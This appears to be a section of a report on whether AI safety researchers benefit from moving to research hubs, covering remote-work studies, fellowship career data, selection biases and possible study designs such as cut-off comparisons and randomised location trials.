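| Study | Nearest case in AI safety | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrip trial | Employee who visits a hub office once a week | Call-centre work is routine and easy to measure |
| Trip.com trial | Employee who comes in three days a week | This person has to live near the office |
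| Emanuel and colleagues | Junior engineer whose teammates are elsewhere | The retailer's engineers all had an employer and reviewers |
| Murata and Nakajima | Hub resident when a leading researcher arrives | Patents may spread ideas differently from open research |
| Lin and colleagues | Remote researcher with co-authors in a hub | Neither author has to live in a hub for a team to be remote |
| de Leon and McQuillin | Remote researcher who attends a conference | Political scientists may depend more on conferences |

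These studies are hardest to apply to independent researchers. The call-centre staff and engineers who worked from home kept their salaries, managers and colleagues, while an independent researcher may have none of these. The trials measure what happens when someone with a job works farther from the office, so they can't show how much harder it is to get a job from a distance.

The Ctrip result on promotion is relevant to hiring only if employers judge outside candidates the way managers judge staff they rarely see. This is plausible in AI safety, where employers rely heavily on the opinions of people who have worked with a candidate. But managers at Ctrip had reliable performance figures for everyone, while an AI safety employer may know almost nothing about an applicant from another country. The disadvantage in hiring could therefore be larger than the one in promotion, though it could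 be much smaller for someone with a well-known paper.

AI safety research may also spread more easily than the inventions in the patent studies. Most of those patents date from before video calls were common, and companies often have reason to keep unfinished work secret. AI safety researchers publish a lot on public forums, where someone in Nairobi can read a new idea on the same day as someone in Berkeley. Researchers outside the hubs still miss what people only say in person, such as which projects have failed or which team is about to hire.

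Emanuel and colleagues' evidence about junior staff probably applies best to AI safety research. They studied recent technical work in which people already had video calls and shared documents, and sitting together still improved junior staff's feedback and code. The study gives experienced researchers much less reason to move, especially if they already have good collaborators where they live.

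## Why movers and stayers are hard to compare

AI safety has only career data on people who chose their own programmes and cities, and no randomised trials like Ctrip's. Most of the datasets don't show where those people lived.

| Data | People followed | Response or coverage | Place recorded | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, career tracking | 101 participants in three online camps | All 101 | No | None |
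| AI Safety Camp, survey | Participants in all camps | 24 of 249 (10%) | No | None |
| BlueDot's 2022 course | 342 people with an offer | Online search for all; survey response rate not published | No | None |
| Kairos's programmes | More than 1,000 participants | About 80 found in full-time roles | No | None |
| MATS survey, 2024 | Alumni of the first four programmes | 72 answers (46%) | No | None |
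| MATS survey, 2025 | Alumni of the first eight programmes | 123 answers; response rate not published | No | None |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 36 fellows | 18 answered the follow-up | Yes, but outcomes not split by place | None |
| MATS publication records | Fellows from the fifth to ninth programmes | 584 entries | No | None |
| Clay's LinkedIn profiles | 647 fellows from nine programmes | A third to a half of alumni, by his estimate | Not in his tables | None |
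| Early Long-Term Future Fund grants | 23 grants | Little information on six | No | None |

Other programmes have the same gaps. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examines what 17 talent programmes have published about their results. None had published a comparison group, and none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

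The datasets also measure different things, so it is risky to let an online programme represent stayers and MATS represent movers. AI Safety Camp's 7.9% counts only people whose careers plausibly changed direction after the camp, while MATS's 78% counts all respondents who were doing alignment research. In the survey for Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, 17 of 24 camp participants (71%) worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. That is much closer to 78%, although counting side projects is lenient and few people answered.

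"Working in AI safety" has no fixed definition. Clay used his own judgement to decide which jobs counted, and he seems to have classified about 30 fellows (4.5%) as working at frontier AI companies but outside their safety teams. Counting these fellows as successes would probably raise movers' success rate more than stayers', because many jobs at those companies are in the Bay Area or London.

### How people who move differ from people who stay

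Fellowships and employers in the hubs pick the strongest applicants they can get, so movers probably had better records than stayers before they left home. This makes moving look more useful than it is. Suppose that 60% of strong newcomers and 20% of other newcomers find research posts, wherever they live. If 70% of movers and 30% of stayers are strong, then 48% of movers and 32% of stayers will find posts, a gap of 16 percentage points even though moving has no effect.

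Comparing only people with similar assessments would not fully remove the gap, because assessments are often wrong. In this example, if reviewers correctly sort people into strong and weak four times in five, a gap of about 11 points remains within each category. Movers rated weak are more likely than stayers rated weak to be strong people whom the reviewers misjudged, because a larger share of movers are strong to begin with.

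Thomas-Walters describes how assessments changed when a senior researcher looked back at earlier ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers had initially been rated "below average".

Commitment to the field probably biases the comparison in the same direction. Moving to Berkeley without a job is expensive, so the people who do it are presumably keener than most, and keen people keep applying after several rejections. In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that these people are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. When MATS asked fellows from winter 2023–24 what they might have done otherwise, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without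 a mentor and 13% with one. Fellows could give more than one answer, so the groups may overlap.

Some of the 30% must also have had savings, or a partner or parent who could pay the bills. Having money to live on helps people both move and find work, so it too makes moving look more useful than it is. The bias should be weaker among people whose fellowship paid for the move.

Visa and nationality rules also mostly favour movers, because they keep some stayers out of jobs in the hubs. But Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, notes that some government posts require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. A Brazilian researcher could move to London and still be ineligible for some policy jobs there.

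Research topic can bias the comparison in either direction. Żurek expects that people working on American policy will need to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, and that people working on European policy will need to be in Brussels. Neither city is a hub as defined here, so a successful policy researcher in Brussels raises the average for stayers. In technical research, many experiments on the most advanced models take place inside companies with offices in the hubs. Those companies' papers attract many citations, so in a study that mixed topics, some of the companies' advantages could look like effects of the city.

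Family ties and career stage often go together, and their combined effect is hard to predict. A parent in mid-career is less likely to move and has less time for unpaid projects, which would lower stayers' results. But people in mid-career also have longer records, and some already have secure jobs. The bias favours stayers most clearly among established academics. A professor in Zurich doesn't need to look for work in Berkeley, so staying can be a result of success.

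Suppose a group of 100 stayers consists of 20 professors with an average citation score of 2, where 1 is normal for papers of the same year and topic, and 80 newcomers who average 0.8. The stayers' overall average is 1.04. A group of 100 movers, all newcomers, averages 1. The stayers' overall average is slightly higher, even though the movers lead by 0.2 among newcomers.

Comparing people at the same career stage would fix this, but only if the records are good enough. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), the education levels for the summer 2026 applicants add up to only 75%, and the share with doctorates falls from 28% to 8% in one round. Missing answers are a more likely explanation for that drop than a sudden loss of interest among people with doctorates.

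Among newcomers, most of these biases probably make moving look better than it is. Including established academics could reverse the overall bias, so a study should analyse the two groups separately.

### When getting hired is what makes people move

Even if movers and stayers were equally able, committed and well off, a natural way of sorting them could produce a large false gap. Suppose 1,000 newcomers all live outside the hubs, and employers hire 140 of them on merit alone. 112 of the jobs require a move to a hub, 28 are remote, and nobody moves without a job.

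Two years later, someone looks up where all 1,000 people live. All 112 movers have jobs, compared with 28 of the 888 stayers (3.2%). Location played no part in the employers' choices, so this gap doesn't show that people need to move to get hired. The movers moved because an employer in a hub had hired them, and everyone who was rejected stayed, so the comparison suffers from selection on the outcome.

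Grouping people by where they lived at the start removes the error. All 1,000 then belong to one group, and the researcher can compare their 14% hiring rate with the rate for similar newcomers who already lived in a hub. Starting outside a hub was no disadvantage if that rate was also 14%, but it may have been one if the rate was 25%.

This comparison measures the effect of starting in a hub. To measure the effect of moving to one, a study needs some people who moved before they had a job. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 move in the first six months, before anyone is hired, and employers still hire 14% of each group. They hire 14 of the early movers and 126 of the other 900, and about 101 of those 126 then have to move.

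| How the study sorts people | Movers hired | Stayers hired |
|---|---|---|
| By whether they had moved by the end | 115 of 201 (57%) | 25 of 799 (3%) |
| By whether they had moved by six months | 14 of 100 (14%) | 126 of 900 (14%) |

A landmark analysis sorts people into movers and stayers at a fixed date and counts only what happens afterwards. It has to leave out anyone who found a job before that date, so the date should be early.

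It also helps with people who move and then give up. If 50 of the early movers fail to find work and go home before the final check, a study that uses only current addresses will count them as stayers. The hiring rate among the early movers still in the hub would be 14 of 50, or 28%, twice the true rate.

Someone could easily make this error with the profiles behind *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by adding each person's current city and comparing the jobs of those inside and outside the hubs. To avoid it, they would need to know where each person lived before the fellowship and when they moved.

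### Why better evidence hasn't appeared

Most programmes have too few participants to reveal anything but very large differences between movers and stayers. Thomas-Walters gives a cohort size of 12 to 16 for LASR Labs and 30 for ARENA, which both train technical researchers. If an ARENA cohort contained 15 movers and 15 stayers, their hiring rates would have to differ by about 36 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

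Programmes also mostly evaluate themselves and publish many of their results to attract applicants or donors. According to Thomas-Walters, LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security appears only in recruitment posts. Talos Network's figure of 70% (58 of 83) appears only in an appeal for donations. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates find impactful roles within six months, but doesn't define an impactful role.

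AI Safety Camp, which has much less money than BlueDot, is the only one of the 17 programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. In the comments under the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested that the camp did this because its fundraising had gone badly, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to. If he is right, funders could get more evaluations by asking for them.

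Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them. He thought these might be better than an independent evaluation, because judging AI safety work requires a lot of technical knowledge. Another reader replied that grantmakers choose between possible grants, which is a different skill from measuring what a programme caused. Because the investigations are private, outsiders can't tell whether they considered where alumni lived.

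Programmes have good reasons to keep individual records private. Applicants supplied their scores and personal details for admissions decisions. Thomas-Walters says a programme should get fresh consent, or document a legitimate interest, before using this information to study careers. A consent box on the application form would solve this for future applicants.

People who leave the field are especially hard to track. One reader of *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* said that when employers receive 300 to 500 applications for each post, capable candidates lose out, get discouraged and eventually find work in other fields. They then have little reason to answer a survey about AI safety or keep an old fellowship on their LinkedIn profile.

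MATS's 2024 survey gives weak evidence of this problem. Three alumni reported working on making AI more capable, but two of them first answered in September, too late for the published figures. Several other people also answered late, so this may be a coincidence.

Missing data on people who quit the field could also bias a comparison between places. If someone quits in Berkeley, former colleagues may still know what they are doing, but someone who quits in a city with no other AI safety researchers can disappear from every record. Counting only the stayers who remain visible would then make staying look more successful than it is.

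Addresses also change. A fellow might spend three months in Berkeley, six in London and the next year in Lisbon, and a database with one location field would keep only the last. Programmes have little everyday reason to ask for an address once the stipend ends.

The wider literature on careers in AI safety is also thin. In late April 2026, Żurek searched roughly the previous three years of posts and documents on hiring needs and talent pipelines and collected everything that turned up. The collection had many gaps, and often the only available sources were outdated or unreliable. The most comprehensive public account of governance hiring needs dated from 2023. Much of the other material came from a few prolific publishers, particularly Kidd and MATS, and, on grantmaking, from Coefficient Giving's staff.

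Żurek, who had worked in AI safety for only four months, warns that the review may contain mistakes. It cites a count from 2023 as the latest good estimate of the field's size, although *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* has a newer one. Its list of information that somebody should publish includes the hiring needs of policy organisations and the number of people working full time on AI safety, but nothing about where people live.

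Evaluation is showing small signs of improvement. Thomas-Walters's audit prompted ML4Good, which runs AI safety training programmes, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.

### Following applicants on either side of a cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed. This is a regression discontinuity design. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably about equally able. A large difference in their later careers is then likely to come from the programme:

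effect at the cut-off = average outcome just above it − average outcome just below it

Researchers could measure whether each person works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. They could use old application scores and public profiles, so no programme would have to change how it admits people. They would need about 400 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. No single programme is large enough, but several could pool their data. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026.

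Real cut-offs are messier than this. For summer 2026, MATS used a combined score to decide which applicants reached its final stage, but more than 100 people reached it by other routes, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026). Mentors also ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who had advanced in the normal way. Scoring just above the line therefore did little to improve an applicant's chance of a place, so a study of that line would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship. Comparing people who received an offer with those left on the waiting list would be better.

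Some rejected applicants also reapply. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. If a third of the people who narrowly missed a place got one later and benefited just as much, comparing them with the people who were accepted at first would show a gain of 10 percentage points when the true gain was 15.

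A reader who had rated ML4Good applicants objected that a programme may exist mainly for its three best participants, who are never near the cut-off. When another reader raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into AI safety without a fellowship. Both could be right, since the best participants might find a job anyway but do much more valuable work because of the programme.

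For someone deciding whether to move, the main weakness of this design is that an in-person fellowship provides much more than a new city. The Astra Fellowship, for example, brought Żurek to the Bay Area but also provided a mentor, new contacts and six months of full-time professional development. A cut-off study would measure their combined effect. Researchers could run the same study at a remote programme such as SPAR and subtract its effect, but SPAR also differs from MATS in hours, funding and selection.

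### Comparing visa approvals with refusals

Visa decisions affect where people can live and are partly outside an applicant's control. Among people who accepted a place in a hub and applied for a visa, a study could compare those who received a visa with those who didn't. Everyone in the study would have wanted to move, which would remove much of the bias from commitment and family ties.

The main weakness is that officials don't refuse people at random. ICEF Monitor, a trade publication on international education, reports that Chinese students have a 99% approval rate for British visas, while refusals and withdrawals are a growing problem among students from some emerging markets. The rates for researchers may differ, but nationality probably matters for them too. Nationality also affects access to good universities, savings and later jobs.

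Comparing applicants of the same nationality would help, but would leave very small groups. Within a nationality, officials may also refuse people for having less money or a weaker job history. A refusal can continue to limit someone's career for years, so the study would measure the harm from being unable to enter the country as well as the harm from living far from a hub.

The American H-1B lottery leaves more to chance, but people need an employer to enter it. It could therefore show how people's careers develop after they can't take up a job offer in the United States, but not whether distance makes it harder to get a first job.

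### Assigning places by lot

The clearest answer would come from a fellowship that chose its fellows and then randomly assigned half to work in a hub and half to work remotely, with the same mentors, hours and stipend. The two groups would then be similar on average in ability, savings and commitment, and in traits nobody had measured. Researchers would analyze everyone in their assigned group, even those who later moved, because removing them would bring back selection on the outcome.

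Organisers might share the concerns Kidd raised about a related proposal to admit MATS fellows at random. Mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and he doesn't want to waste their time when very powerful AI may be only a few years away. Randomising only the location would let mentors keep the fellows they chose, but mentors who prefer to work in person might still refuse.

Recruiting enough people would also be difficult. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would again take about 800 people, more than six MATS cohorts even if every fellow agreed to take part. A smaller trial could measure outcomes that vary less or appear sooner, such as how often fellows received feedback, but these matter less than career outcomes.

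The trial's main weakness is that it would exclude people without visas and those who couldn't leave their families, and distance may affect these people differently. It would also measure the effect of about three months in a hub, which could be much smaller than the effect of living there for years.

A successful trial could still overstate what the field gains when people move. Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds a researcher only if nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If fellows in the hub were only beating remote fellows to the same vacancies, moving would help an individual fellow, but paying for everyone to move would create no extra jobs.
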